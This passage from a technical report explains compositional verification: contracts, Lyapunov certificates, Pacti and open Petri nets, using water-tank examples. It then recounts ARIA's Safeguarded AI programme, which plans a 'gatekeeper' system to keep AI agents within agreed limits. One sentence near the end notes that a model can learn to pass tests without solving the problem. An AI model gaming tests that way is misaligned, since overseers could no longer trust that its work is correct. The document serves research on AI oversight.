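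Adding deadlines to the guarantees makes the mistake clear. Suppose each controller takes a minute to react, so it guarantees that its valve opens by minute t + 1 if the other opens by minute t. With only these guarantees, each valve would have to open a minute before the other, which is impossible. One valve therefore needs another reason to open, such as a timer.

*Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (2026) has a three-step "circular" rule for combining guarantees about two components. First, component 2 guarantees some property without relying on component 1. Component 1 then assumes this property and guarantees a second one, which component 2 uses to guarantee the goal. The argument uses component 2 twice, but no property is used to prove itself. The rule covers machines that make random choices and have unknown parameters, and its conclusion holds for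 all parameter values that satisfy all three steps.

### Certificates for wired machines

Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, add contracts to the theory of Moore machines and lenses. A certified machine has a set φ of safe states, an assumption α about its inputs and a guarantee γ about its outputs, which satisfy two conditions:

```
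if φ(state) and α(input),  then φ(next state)
if φ(state),               then γ(output)
```

The two conditions have the same form as a Moore machine's update and readout functions. Capucci and Myers therefore treat a certified machine as a Moore machine built from sets that each have a marked subset, instead of from plain sets.

A wiring diagram is also a lens, so it can have a certificate. This requires the guarantees of the inner boxes, together with the assumption about the outer input, to imply the assumptions of the inner boxes. The inner guarantees must also imply the outer guarantee. Under the rule COMP, the composite is certified if the wiring diagram and all the machines in it are certified.

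For the two-way tanks, Euler's method with a one-minute step gives two Moore machines, each of which outputs its level and receives the other's. If h1 ≤ 6, h2 ≤ 4 and u ≤ 1, then

```
next h1  =  0.5 h1 + 0.5 h2 + u   ≤  3 + 2 + 1  =  6
next h2  =  0.5 h1 + 0.25 h2      ≤  3 + 1      =  4
```

The wiring only passes the levels between the tanks, so its conditions hold immediately, and COMP gives both bounds at every step. The circular reasoning is valid because the assumptions are about the current levels and the conclusions are about the next ones. With a two-minute step, the next h2 is h1 - 0.5 h2, which can be 6 if tank 1 is at its bound and tank 2 is empty. The certificate then fails, which is correct because Euler's method diverges at that step length.

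The delay between input and output is essential. A plain wire guarantees an output of at most 1 if its input is at most 1, but two wires joined in a loop can carry any value. A wire is not a Moore machine, because its output depends directly on its input.

The second rule, SUBST, transfers certificates along maps between machines. If machine S maps to a certified machine S′, then S is certified as well. For example, with its drain plugged, the two-way plant maps to a single vessel whose level is h1 + h2. With the pump off, the vessel's level can't rise, so "at most 5 metres" is a certificate for it. SUBST turns this into the certificate h1 + h2 ≤ 5 for the plant.

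### Stability and slack

These certificates show that the levels stay within bounds, but not that they return to equilibrium after a disturbance. Eduardo Sontag's input-to-state stability is the usual way to formalize that return. A system is input-to-state stable if its deviation from equilibrium never exceeds the sum of two terms. The first depends on the initial deviation and fades with time, and the second depends on the largest disturbance to the input.

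To prove it, an engineer can look for a Lyapunov function φ that is zero at equilibrium and positive elsewhere. With time in minutes, the condition in Capucci and Myers's framework is

```
rate of change of φ  ≤  α(input) - φ + λ(φ)
```

The function λ, called the slack, measures how far the decay may fall short of the standard rate. If λ multiplies φ by a constant, that constant must be less than 1 for any decay to remain.

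Wiring also uses up slack. In a cascade, let a be the outer input, m the signal from the first machine to the second, and o the output. The general condition on certified wiring then becomes

```
α1(a) + κ(γ1(m) + γ2(o))  ≥  α1(a) + α2(m)
```

where κ is the slack of the wiring. Since γ2(o) can be zero, this amounts to κ(γ1(m)) ≥ α2(m). In words, the guarantee of the first machine must cover the assumption of the second. (Capucci and Myers's own example has α1 in place of α2 here, apparently because the indices were swapped.) The slacks of the machines and the wiring add up, and the total must still leave some decay.

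We can test this on the one-way cascade. Let x1 and x2 be the deviations of the levels from equilibrium and v the deviation of the inflow, so that

```
dx1/dt = v - x1/2         dx2/dt = x1/2 - x2/4
```

Take φ1 = w x1² and φ2 = x2², with a weight w still to be chosen. For the upper tank, φ1 changes at the rate 2w x1 v - φ1, and any positive slack is enough to absorb the term with v. For the lower tank, φ2 changes at the rate x1 x2 - 0.5 x2². The product x1 x2 is at most d x2² + x1²/(4d) for any positive d, so

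```
rate of change of φ2  ≤  x1²/(4d) - (0.5 - d) φ2
```

The lower tank therefore has slack 0.5 + d. The wiring needs a slack of 1/(4dw) to cover x1²/(4d) using w x1². With the best choice of d, the two slacks add up to 0.5 + 1/√w.

For the plain sum x1² + x2², the total is at least 1.5, so the rule fails. With w = 4, the lower tank and the wiring already use up the whole allowance of 1, so this just fails too. Any w above 4 works. With w = 16, slacks of 1/8 for the upper tank, 5/8 for the lower tank and 1/8 for the wiring add up to 7/8, and the result for V = 16 x1² + x2² is

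```
rate of change of V  ≤  128 v² - V/8
```

This proves stability, but the bound is loose. If the inflow is off by at most 0.1, the bound on the lower tank's long-run deviation is 3.2 metres, while the true limit is 0.4 metres.

The rule also rejects functions that work, such as the plain sum. With v = 0, the sum changes at the rate -x1² + x1 x2 - 0.5 x2², which is negative unless both levels are at equilibrium. An engineer who has both equations is better off differentiating the sum. The rule is more useful when two teams keep their equations private and exchange only α, γ and the slacks. Capucci and Myers leave software for such checks to future work.

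### Guarantees with probabilities

Some guarantees hold only with high probability. Suppose that on any day with u ≤ 1, the upper tank breaks its contract with probability at most 0.001 and the lower tank with probability at most 0.002. The plant can exceed its bound only if at least one tank breaks its contract, so it exceeds its bound with probability at most 0.001 + 0.002 = 0.003. This sum is a union bound, which holds even if the failures are not independent.

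For two reliable components, the union bound is only slightly higher than the actual probability that at least one fails. If they fail with probabilities 0.001 and 0.002, the bound is 0.003. The actual probability is 0.002998 if the failures are independent and 0.002 if they coincide as often as possible. For 1,000 components that each fail with probability 0.001, however, the bound is 1, which gives no information. The actual probability would be about 0.63 if the failures were independent and 0.001 if all the components always failed together.

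Each probability must also hold for every input that the contract permits. Suppose the lower tank's supplier measured a failure probability of 0.002 using varied flows on a test rig. A steady flow of 1 might cause more failures, even though the contract permits it. Adding the two probabilities would then underestimate the risk.

When tasks are done one after another, their success probabilities can be multiplied. In 2023, Žikelić and colleagues trained a neural-network controller and a learned certificate for each subtask. Each certificate is a supermartingale, like the function 2⁻ⁿ that bounded the random water level, and bounds the probability of reaching a target region while avoiding unsafe states. If each of ten subtasks succeeds with probability at least 0.99 from every state where the previous one can end, the whole sequence succeeds with probability at least 0.904. Work from 2024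 and 2025 uses supermartingales for properties such as "the tank is emptied again and again". Capucci and Myers hope to extend their rules to these certificates.

### Software for contracts

Pacti, an open-source tool that Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2023), in *Pacti*, describe, calculates with contracts made of linear inequalities. For the cascade, let U be the highest inflow, Q the highest flow between the tanks and H the highest level in the lower tank. With walls of 3 metres on the upper tank and 4.5 on the lower one, the contracts could be

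```
upper tank:   if U ≤ 1.5,    then Q ≤ U
lower tank:   if Q ≤ 1.125,  then H ≤ 4Q
whole:        if U ≤ 1.125,  then H ≤ 4U
```

Pacti's method derives the last line from the other two. It uses the upper tank's guarantee to replace the assumption about Q with one about U, then eliminates Q from the guarantees. The result shows that the plant can take 12.5 per cent more inflow than the specification allows.

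The exact composition formula would produce a longer contract that still mentions Q. Pacti returns a simpler contract with a stronger assumption or a weaker guarantee, which is safe but can be pessimistic. For a digital filter, Pacti bounded the rounding error at 0.769, while trying every input gave a maximum error of 0.688.

Pacti does not compose two components if each one's assumption depends on the other's output, so it would reject the two-way tanks even though their bounds are sound. A modeller can avoid this by treating each minute as a component whose inputs are the levels at its start and whose outputs are the levels at its end, so that the minutes form a cascade.

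Two older tools, AGREE and OCRA, accept contracts about the order of events, such as "after an alarm, the valve stays shut until someone resets it". Rouquette, Pinto and Incer (2024), in *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, compare them with Pacti:

| Tool | Language of the contracts | What it works out |
|---|---|---|
| AGREE | a synchronous language, in which all components advance in step | whether connected components refine a given contract |
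| OCRA | linear temporal logic, with operators such as "always" and "eventually" | whether connected components refine a given contract |
| Pacti | linear inequalities | the contract of the whole, the contract of a missing part, and refinement |

AGREE and OCRA fit better when the order of events matters and the engineer already has a specification for the whole system. Pacti is more useful early in a design, before anyone knows what the whole system can guarantee.

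Rouquette and colleagues used Pacti to plan a small spacecraft's approach to an asteroid. Each task, such as charging the battery or sending data to Earth, has contracts that relate the battery, data storage and navigation at its start to those at its end. They generated 200 versions of the spacecraft's capabilities and tested each against 100 sets of mission requirements:

| | 5-step mission | 20-step mission |
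|---|---|---|
| Compositions | 2,016 | 10,200 |
| Merges | 1,680 | 8,000 |
| Time to build the contracts | 16.3 seconds | 97.8 seconds |
| Workable combinations out of 20,000 | 401 | 244 |
| Time to test the combinations | 3 min 10 s | 4 min 11 s |

These times, from a 16-core workstation, are short enough for engineers to try many designs. The bounds widened towards the end of a mission, where no later task constrained them. Rouquette and colleagues recommend checking the bounds against simulations.

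Their second study concerned an aircraft's fuel system, where the fuel also absorbs heat from the engine and electronics. Heat flow is nonlinear because it is the product of fuel flow and temperature, so they fixed the flows and repeated the analysis for many values. With a fixed heat exchanger, no single setting of the fuel and air flows kept temperatures within limits at every altitude and thrust. Two pump settings seemed to be enough when the heat exchanger was controlled.

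Pacti can also handle probabilities as ordinary numbers. In one of Incer and colleagues' examples, a car should stop at a crossing for pedestrians, and its required probability of behaving safely falls as the distance to the crossing grows. From this requirement and the controller's contract, Pacti computes that the camera system must recognise a pedestrian about 96 per cent of the time at a distance of 1 unit and about 71 per cent at 5 units. The controller's contract comes from fitting a line to probabilities calculated for a sample of recognition rates, so the reliability of these figures depends on that fit.

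Pacti does not check that a component satisfies its contract. For the tanks, somebody has to prove from the differential equation that an inflow of at most 1 keeps the outflow at or below 1. For a camera system, engineers have to estimate the recognition rate from test images, and the contract for the whole car depends on those images resembling the crossings the car will encounter.

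## When do results about the parts fail for the whole?

Engineers can combine contracts mechanically because a proven rule exists for combining guarantees. Many other properties have no such rule, even in languages that can connect any two models with matching interfaces. A language composes if connecting two of its models always gives another model with a defined meaning, while a property composes if its value for the whole follows from its values for the parts. For example, connecting two tanks always gives a plant with well-defined equations, but the plant's settling time doesn't follow from the tanks' settling times. For such cases, Libkind and Myers suggest deriving what one can from the parts and then studying how the whole differs from that result.

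### Water that crosses back

Suppose two teams model the two buildings of a waterworks as open Petri nets. Each token is a batch of water, and each building can move batches in two ways:

```
filter house:    A → B        C → D
dosing house:    B → C        D → E
```

The buildings share the places B, C and D. A batch can get from A to E only by going to the dosing house, back to the filter house and then to the dosing house again.

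The reachability relation of an open net pairs each arrangement of tokens on its inputs with every arrangement on its outputs that the net can reach from it with no tokens left elsewhere. The filter house has the input A and the outputs B, C and D. It can only turn n batches at A into n batches at B. The dosing house has the inputs B, C and D and the output E, and only batches that start at D can reach E. The two relations can be chained only where the arrangements in the middle match. The first relation puts every batch at B and the second requires every batch at D, so they match only when there are no batches. The chained relations therefore include no way for water to get from A to E.

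Baez and Master (2018), in *Open Petri Nets*, use this pair of nets (without the water) as their counterexample. They also prove that chaining never gives a false positive, since the whole net can do everything that the chained relations allow. Because only this inclusion holds, the map from nets to reachability relations is called lax:

```
reach(P) then reach(Q)   ⊆   reach(P then Q)
```

*Obstructions to Compositionality* (Puca, Hadzihasanovic and colleagues, 2023) uses "oplax" for the opposite direction and "strong" for the case where both sides match. A lax result is dangerous for safety checks because it can miss possibilities. If somebody spills solvent at A and E is the drinking-water main, a check based on the chained relations would wrongly show that the main is safe. Credal sets err in the other direction, because combining the sets for the parts can give too many possibilities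 but never too few.

One remedy is to keep more information about each part. Baez and Master's operational semantics assigns to each net the category of all its processes, whatever arrangements of tokens they start and end with. The filter house's category includes the step from C to D, which its reachability relation omits because C isn't an input. Gluing the categories of the two buildings gives exactly the category of the whole waterworks.

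Another remedy is to restrict the connections. An open net is one-way if no transition puts tokens into its inputs or takes tokens from its outputs. Baez and Master conjecture that reachability composes exactly for such nets, and *An Open Petri Net Implementation of Gene Regulatory Networks* (2019) still lists this as a conjecture. The intuition is that when two one-way nets are joined, the first only adds tokens to the shared boundary and the second only removes them, so the first net can take all its steps before the second takes any. The one-way cascade of tanks has this form, but the tanks with a two-way pipe don't.

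Puca and colleagues find the same gap for paths in ordinary graphs and close it by simplifying one part. In the waterworks, this means merging B and D in the filter house's model, so that the model no longer distinguishes water filtered once from water filtered twice. In this model, the filter house can deliver a batch from A directly to D, and chaining then gives the route to E. Merging places can also create routes that don't exist in the real plant. This is acceptable for a safety check, since at worst it leads to rejecting a safe plant.

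### A cause outside the diagram

Suppose two pumps empty the lower tank, and either one is enough to prevent an overflow. Each fails on 1 per cent of days. A diagram with two separate boxes models the failures as independent, so both pumps fail on the same day with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001.

Now suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures come from power cuts that stop both pumps. Power cuts then happen on 0.1 per cent of days, and each pump fails for its own reasons on about 0.9 per cent:

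```
both fail  ≈  0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009  ≈  0.0011
```

This is 11 times the first figure. Adding a third pump hardly helps, because a power cut stops that pump too. The diagram with separate boxes gives a probability of 0.000001 that all three fail, but the real probability is about 0.001.

The diagram without the power supply passes every check. Its wires match, its probabilities sum to 1, and each pump has the failure rate its supplier promised. A proof that both pumps fail with probability 0.0001 is correct for that diagram. But the diagram is missing a wire, and a checker can't detect that the wire should be there.

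Once an engineer knows about the shared cause, it is easy to add:

```
             ┌──[ pump 1 ]──
[ power ]──●
             └──[ pump 2 ]──
```

Each pump now takes the state of the power supply as an input. A pump fails with probability about 0.009 when the power is on and always fails when the power is off. Composing the boxes gives a probability of 0.0011 that both pumps fail.

A shared cause that nobody has thought of is harder to find. Testing one pump at a time can't reveal it, because each pump fails on 1 per cent of days in both models. It can be found from records of both pumps together, but slowly. Over 10,000 days, or about 27 years, we would expect both pumps to fail on the same day once if they are independent and 11 times if they share the power supply.

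Without such records, a cautious engineer can drop the assumption of independence. The two pumps can't fail together more often than either one fails, so the probability of losing both is at most 0.01. This bound is safe, but it is no better than the figure for a single pump. Less drastically, the engineer can treat the shared fraction as a Knightian unknown. If the engineer can justify an upper limit of one tenth for that fraction, the probability of losing both pumps lies between 0.0001 and 0.0011.

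### Errors that accumulate

Models of parts are usually approximate, so a certificate for the whole needs to account for their combined error. A common measure of error for random systems is the total variation distance. The distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. The distance between two kernels is the largest distance, over all inputs, between their output distributions for the same input. For example, if two models of an alarm agree about faulty pumps but give false alarm rates of 0.05 and 0.07 for working ones, the distance between the models is 0.02.

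When boxes run one after another, the total error is at most the sum of their errors. If each of 100 steps is off by at most 0.001, the whole sequence is off by at most 0.1. A real system can come close to this limit. Suppose a valve sticks with probability 0.001 each day and stays stuck, but the model assumes it never sticks. After 100 days, the valve is stuck with probability 0.095.

Now suppose a maintenance crew frees a stuck valve with probability 1/2 each day. Each day then halves the old error and adds at most 0.001, so the total error never exceeds 0.002. A step is a contraction if it multiplies every distance by at most some fixed c less than 1. If each such step also adds a new error of at most ε, and the model starts out exact, the total error stays below ε/(1 - c).

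No kernel can increase the total variation distance between two distributions. Errors measured in metres or in numbers of people have no such protection, and the same new error at each step can have very different effects:

| System | Factor applied to old error | New error per step | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower tank, open drain | 0.78 per minute | 1 cm | at most about 4.5 cm |
| Lower tank, plugged drain | 1 per minute | 1 cm | up to 60 cm after an hour |
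| Infections that double weekly | 2 per week | 1 case | up to 1,023 cases after ten weeks |

Contraction can also disappear when parts are connected in a loop. Suppose each of two controllers halves its own error at every step but adds 0.8 times the other's error. If one controller stays exact, the other's error dies out. But if both start with the same error, that error grows by 30 per cent per step. The co-simulated tanks had a similar problem. The engineer has to check the loop as a whole. For the two controllers, the errors die out only if the factor of 0.8 is reduced to below 0.5.

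Conditioning on an observation can magnify a model's error in a single step. Suppose the pump is faulty on 1 per cent of days, and the alarm detects 95 per cent of faults. The false alarm rate is 0.001 in the model and 0.011 in reality, so the two kernels are only 0.01 apart. After an alarm, however, the probability of a fault is 0.91 in the model and 0.47 in reality. Dividing by the small probability of an alarm magnifies the difference, as it did with rounding errors. The rule that errors add up therefore holds for programs without observations, and a program that conditions on rare evidence needs a separate bound.

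### Building distances into the language

Piedeleu and colleagues wanted equations with an error margin for their string diagrams. *Quantitative Monoidal Algebra* (Lobbia, Różowski and colleagues, 2024), which ARIA helped to fund, develops a general theory of such equations. Its rules can require s and t to be at most ε apart instead of equal, and further rules determine how the margins combine. For finite stochastic matrices, the paper gives a complete set of rules for total variation distance, so every true bound on the distance between two matrices has a proof that a computer could check.

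Their theorem uses a kind of parallel composition in which the two boxes are alternatives and only one runs, as with the stacked tapes of Bonchi and Cioffo. The error of the pair is then the larger of the two errors. When two pumps run at the same time, both errors contribute, so the safe bound is their sum.

In *Parametric Iteration in Resource Theories*, Di Giorgio, Sobocinski and Voorneveld (2025) study errors that become negligible as some parameter grows, such as the length of a secret key. They prove that these errors remain negligible when processes are composed or repeated. One of their examples is von Neumann's method for getting a fair coin from a biased one, with a limit on the number of attempts. If the coin lands heads with probability 0.6, each attempt fails with probability 0.52. Twenty attempts all fail with probability about 0.000002, so the result differs from a fair flip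 by at most that much. With 40 attempts, the bound is about 0.000000000004.

Total variation is a poor measure for water levels because it ignores how far apart two values are. If a model gives a level of exactly 4.01 metres and the true level is exactly 4, the distance is 1, the maximum. Kantorovich and Wasserstein distances avoid this by measuring how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, which is 1 centimetre here. *Coalgebraic Behavioral Metrics* (Baldan, Bonchi and colleagues, 2017) generalises these distances to many kinds of system that change in steps. The modeller specifies how a distance between states determines a distance between their possible next steps, and the theory derives a distance between the behaviours that start from those states.

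*A Diagrammatic Axiomatisation of Behavioural Distance of Nondeterministic Processes* (Różowski, Piedeleu and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to string diagrams for processes that can make choices but have no probabilities. If two processes match for exactly n steps, the distance between them is 2⁻ⁿ. Composing processes never increases this distance, and the rules for proving bounds on it are complete.

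The distance halves with each step because the definition discounts later differences, not because the processes correct errors. Suppose two controllers behave identically for 20 steps, and then one opens the wrong valve and floods the plant. The distance between them is still less than one millionth. Such a small distance can be reassuring for a ten-step task, but it can't support the claim that a tank never overflows.

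Filippo Bonchi at the University of Pisa leads Monoidal Coalgebraic Metrics, an active project in the ARIA programme that Dalrymple set out. Judging by its name, the project concerns distances like those of Baldan and colleagues for systems that compose in sequence and in parallel. Bonchi and Cioffo's tape diagrams, which the programme also helped fund, could be a basis for such distances, but so far their equations cover only exact equality.

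### When splitting costs more than it saves

The operational semantics of open Petri nets composes exactly, but that doesn't make reachability easy to decide. Baez and Master recall two older results about single Petri nets. Ernst Mayr showed in 1984 that an algorithm can always decide whether one arrangement of tokens is reachable from another. Richard Lipton showed in 1976 that any such algorithm needs at least exponential space in the worst case. Splitting a plant into parts therefore doesn't guarantee an easy check, because a single part can be this hard.

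Splitting a model works best when its parts share few variables. Suppose two parts have 25 on-off variables each and share three of them. The whole has 47 variables and about 140 trillion states, but a table showing whether one part can take the shared variables from one state to another has only 64 entries. If the parts share 20 variables instead, the whole has 30 variables and about a billion states, but the table has about a trillion entries. Searching the whole then takes less computation than filling in the table, which also omits what happens inside the part.

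Choices make the summary of a part even larger. In a Markov decision process, where the state changes randomly in response to actions, the best action in one part can depend on what happens after the process leaves it. For example, a risky action may be worthwhile only if the next part can recover from a failure. *Compositional Probabilistic Model Checking with String Diagrams of MDPs* (Watanabe, Eberhart and colleagues, 2023) computes optimal expected rewards for such processes part by part, and its experiments show performance advantages.

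*Compositional Verification of Almost-Sure Büchi Objectives in MDPs* (2025) describes two compositional methods for related two-player games. One lists every strategy that assigns a fixed move to each state of a part, and the other avoids this list. The choice of algorithm matters a great deal because a part with 30 states and two moves in each has more than a billion such strategies.

Feedback adds the problem of finding suitable assumptions. The contracts for the two-way tanks used the bounds h1 ≤ 6 and h2 ≤ 4, which came from solving the equations for the whole plant. Suppose instead that each team knows only its own tank's equation. The first team starts with a generous bound of 9 metres, the second works out what this implies for tank 2, and the first uses the answer to improve its own bound:

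```
round 1:   h1 ≤ 9.00    so   h2 ≤ 6.00
round 2:   h1 ≤ 8.00    so   h2 ≤ 5.33
round 3:   h1 ≤ 7.33    so   h2 ≤ 4.89
round 4:   h1 ≤ 6.89    so   h2 ≤ 4.59
round 5:   h1 ≤ 6.59    so   h2 ≤ 4.40
```

After five rounds, the teams have shown that the water in tank 2 stays below the top of its 4.5-metre wall. If the pipe carries 20 times as much water for the same difference in levels, they need 93 rounds. If the opening is so wide that the levels are always equal, the bounds never improve, because each team can only repeat the other's bound.

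Verifying the tanks together works better here. With the wide opening, index reduction leaves a single equation for both levels, which immediately gives the bound of 4 metres. More generally, an engineer can group strongly coupled parts, verify each group as a unit, and use contracts only where groups affect each other weakly or in one direction. The groups can't be too large, since every extra on-off component doubles the number of joint states. But a pair of tanks is small, and once it is verified, engineers can verify the rest of the plant using only the limit on the pair's inflow and a bound on its drain outflow.

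## What did the ARIA Safeguarded AI programme commission?

In 2024, ARIA began paying researchers to define a single language that would cover probability, unknown choices, physical feedback and proofs. None of the languages described so far covers all four. The work is part of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed and directed until 2026. ARIA calls the theory strand technical area 1.1 (TA1.1).

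### The original plan

In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple intended the language for a "gatekeeper", an AI system that works out the consequences of another AI agent's actions and keeps that agent within agreed limits. The programme had three areas, each meant to answer an objection. The first, called scaffolding, would build the modelling language, its software and its proof checker, to answer the objection that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world. The machine-learning area would train AI systems to write models, search for proofs and control equipment, to answer the objection that a provably safe controller could never compete with an ordinary one. The applications area would use such a controller in a setting such as a power grid, to answer the objection that nobody would adopt one.

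Dalrymple also had a political aim, based on a simplified game-theoretic model. In the model, it would be rational for the leading players in AI to agree to use superhuman AI only inside safeguards of this kind if they believed the safeguards would take less than about 15 years to develop and would yield more than 5 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI along the way.

On 4 and 5 March 2024, researchers met in Birmingham to look for problems that one or a few students could solve in 3 to 24 months. In *Programme Discussion Report*, Dalrymple (2024) argues that a new language is needed because existing languages for digital twins (models that mirror real equipment), such as Modelica and Microsoft's DTDL, can't adequately express or version-control probabilistic models, let alone proofs about neural controllers. The criticism about probability is fair, but the one about version control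 is only partly fair, because engineers can track changes to Modelica files, though only as edits to text.

One group in Birmingham discussed naming unknown choices, which Liell-Cock and Staton have since implemented. The participants also came close to agreeing that systems and specifications should form two separate double categories. In both, an object would mean a collection of histories, together with what each history looks like at the interfaces. A system satisfies a specification if some map from the system's histories to the permitted ones leaves the interfaces unchanged. For the cascade, the map sends each history that satisfies the equations to itself in the set of histories where h2 stays below 4.5 metres. Proof certificates would ultimately represent such maps.

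### The call and its budget

Dalrymple's call for proposals followed on 11 April 2024. It offered up to £3.5 million for an expected 10 to 16 projects in the first year, with an estimated £1.9 million for a second phase from September 2025 to September 2026. The £3.5 million includes VAT, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Clarification questions*. Together, the two amounts come to £5.4 million, or about 9 per cent of the programme's budget. These are planned amounts and may differ from what ARIA has paid.

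Applicants had to pick a problem that the whole effort might plausibly depend on, and state the theorems they hoped to prove precisely enough that a proof assistant could in principle read them. They did not have to propose a complete language. Twice a year, the funded researchers would rate each other's collaboration in a confidential survey. Dalrymple wanted the survey and the other success criteria to approximate each project's Shapley value, a game-theory measure of how much a member adds to a group, averaged over all the orders in which the members could have joined.

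The final product was to be a single "dissertation-length definition" of languages for world models, probabilistic specifications, neural-network controllers and proof certificates. It would give the languages' syntax and formal semantics, and a data structure suited to version control. ARIA planned to choose one lead author for it in the second phase because it expected the best candidate to stand out during the first.

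### What the language has to express

The call has a long list of desirable features, which in shortened form looks like this:

| Feature | What the call lists |
|---|---|
| Kinds of world model | Petri nets, differential equations, Markov processes, games, hybrid systems, Bayesian networks, probabilistic programs |
| Kinds of uncertainty | probability, nondeterminism, partiality |
| Ways to combine models | switching between modes, systems that agree on a shared interface, outputs that set another model's parameters |
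| Relations between models | exact simulation, coarse-graining, approximation within a known distance |
| Certificates | at least two kinds, with room for more |
| Neural networks | about 100 million parameters, without treating the network as a black box |
| Changes | a small edit to a part should need only small edits to the whole and its proofs |

Partiality means a model may give no result, either because a calculation never ends or because its assumptions contradict each other, as when an observation in a probabilistic program fails.

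The specifications are combinations of linear inequalities between probabilities at different times, and they must hold in every permitted case. An example for the tanks is "from every permitted starting level, either the pump is faulty at noon with probability above 0.01, or the lower tank is overflowing at one o'clock with probability at most 0.001". This doesn't cover an overflow that starts at half past twelve and ends before one o'clock. To cover it, a modeller can add a variable that switches on at the first overflow and stays on, and bound the probability that it is on at one o'clock.

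ARIA told applicants that it was willing to give up decidability for a language this expressive, which means there need not be a procedure that can settle every question about whether a model meets its specification. An AI system may therefore fail to find a proof even when the specification holds. Such a failure can delay the approval of a safe controller, but it can't cause an unsafe one to be approved.

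### The comparison with Codd

Dalrymple hoped the language could have an effect like that of the relational model, which Edgar Codd published in 1970. Codd described a database as a collection of tables and gave an algebra for combining them. A program could then retrieve data without depending on how the machine stored it, so engineers could change the storage without rewriting the program. The query language SQL grew out of this work.

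Willems's variable sharing, one way of connecting systems, works almost exactly like Codd's join operation. A join takes two tables with a column in common and keeps the pairs of rows that agree on it. Variable sharing keeps the pairs of histories that agree on the shared variable. The upper tank corresponds to a table of pairs (u, q) and the lower tank to a table of pairs (q, h2), and joining them on q gives the cascade.

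The new task is harder than Codd's. A join of two finite tables always finishes, but a tank has infinitely many possible histories. Connecting two random tanks also leaves a choice between several joint distributions, which never happened with Codd's joins because his rows had no probabilities attached. In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann keeps the comparison with Codd but expects AI agents, not people, to be the heaviest users.

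### The 22 projects

ARIA's list of theory projects in August 2026 had 22 entries, 15 of them active and 7 closed. Going by their titles, they fall roughly into five groups:

| Problem | Leads of active projects | Leads of closed projects |
|---|---|---|
| How systems connect, and how to state specifications for them | Myers; Capucci; Gambino; Corfield | Master and Mihejevs |
| Probability and other uncertainty | Staton; Sobocinski; Rajani and Orchard | Kammar; Zanasi; Kosoy |
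| Distances and simplified models | Bonchi; Rosas | |
| Processes that run at the same time | Hadzihasanovic; Kavvos | Yoshida; Silva |
| Certificates and verification, including neural networks | Abate; Giacobbe; Calinescu; Komendantskaya and Atkey | Gogioso |

The first group has produced the most general results, with Libkind and Myers's DOTS and Capucci and Myers's rules for combining certificates. On uncertainty, Liell-Cock and Staton have a working library for programs with finitely many outcomes, and Zanasi helped find a complete set of equations for discrete probabilistic programs. Bonchi and Cioffo's tape diagrams don't yet cover distances. On simultaneous processes, Hadzihasanovic's 2023 work with Puca, on routes that can't be found from the parts alone, predates the programme. In the last group, Giacobbe and colleagues trained neural networks to serve as certificates in 2024 work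 that Ammann cites.

By 6 November 2025, three weeks before announcing its change of direction, ARIA already listed the seven projects as closed, so the closures had no obvious connection to that change. More likely, the first round of funding ran out in September 2025, and "closed" may only mean that a project finished on schedule. ARIA's *Funded projects* still listed the same seven as closed in late September 2026.

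### Why the programme changed direction

ARIA had planned to award £18 million to a single non-profit organisation for the machine-learning work, but cancelled that area in November 2025, shortly before applications were due to close. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than expected. General models would soon have many of the needed skills, so a specialised team seemed much less valuable. By then, Dalrymple thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select no applicant. ARIA moved the £18 million to tooling, the area previously called scaffolding.

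The decision fits the original design, in which the checker doesn't depend on who or what found the proof, so a general model can replace a specialised one without weakening the guarantee. But the cancelled area was also supposed to train controllers that are easy to verify, and a model that is good at proofs doesn't by itself make someone else's neural controller verifiable.

At the same time, ARIA widened the toolkit's scope from the control of physical equipment to software, hardware, groups of AI agents and less formal kinds of knowledge. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for infrastructure such as water systems, which once communicated over dedicated wires and now use the internet. Dalrymple also expected AI companies to want the tools for training. A model can learn to pass a set of tests without solving the problem, but it is much harder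 to get a wrong solution past a small trusted checker that requires a proof covering every case.

ARIA then changed the programme's applications, dropping a planned funding round for physical systems and turning to cybersecurity. It had wanted to show that a verified way of deploying AI carried far less risk than a general-purpose chat service, while companies might still decide against making high-risk AI openly available. By early 2026, ARIA considered that hope disproved. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme has therefore given up the political half of its 2024 plan and now aims to make society more resilient.

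Ammann had succeeded Dalrymple as programme director by the end of April 2026 (ARIA, 2026), and Dalrymple became a technical adviser. In a thesis published the next month, Ammann prioritises cybersecurity and sets the programme's end for late 2027. Ammann cites HACMS, an earlier US defence programme in which formally verified software withstood skilled attackers on real machines, including a crewed helicopter. Verification scaled poorly to larger systems, but Ammann expects AI to change that. In the cybersecurity call, ARIA (2026) argues that leaving attackers fewer openings lets defenders concentrate their limited resources. By late November, ARIA was backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, and in early December it was still taking applications for more.

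*Epistemic Traps* objects that the truth may lie outside every available model. This objection is weaker for software, because a program's text is known exactly, while the coefficient of a tank's outlet has to be measured. However, a proof about a firewall still depends on assumptions about the processor and the attacker.

Cybersecurity is a poor test of the theory because a firewall has discrete states, and engineers can state many of its most important properties without probabilities. Ammann describes the programme as progressing from discrete to continuous systems, and from certainty to probability and then to imprecise probability. Most of the first applications are likely to fall near the start of that progression, so success with them would be little evidence that anyone can model a power grid in the new language.

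### The technical aims of 2026

Ammann's central theoretical aim is a common base for defining and combining many modelling languages, which the thesis calls a meta-ontology. An ontology lists the kinds of thing in the world and how they can be related, while a meta-ontology is a framework for writing such descriptions. Dalrymple gave differential equations as one example in 2024. Dalrymple's reason for working at this level was that the world is too complicated to build its categories into a language in advance.

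The base should also put almost no limits on the states a system can have. Ammann considers finite, discrete and finite-dimensional state spaces too narrow and, like Dalrymple in 2024, requires only that a space be σ-compact, meaning that countably many compact pieces cover it. For a water level, the intervals from 0 to 1 metre, 0 to 2, 0 to 3 and so on are compact, and together they contain every possible level. Compactness helps with proofs because whenever a collection of open regions covers a compact piece, finitely many of those regions are enough to cover it, so a proof that goes region by region can finish.

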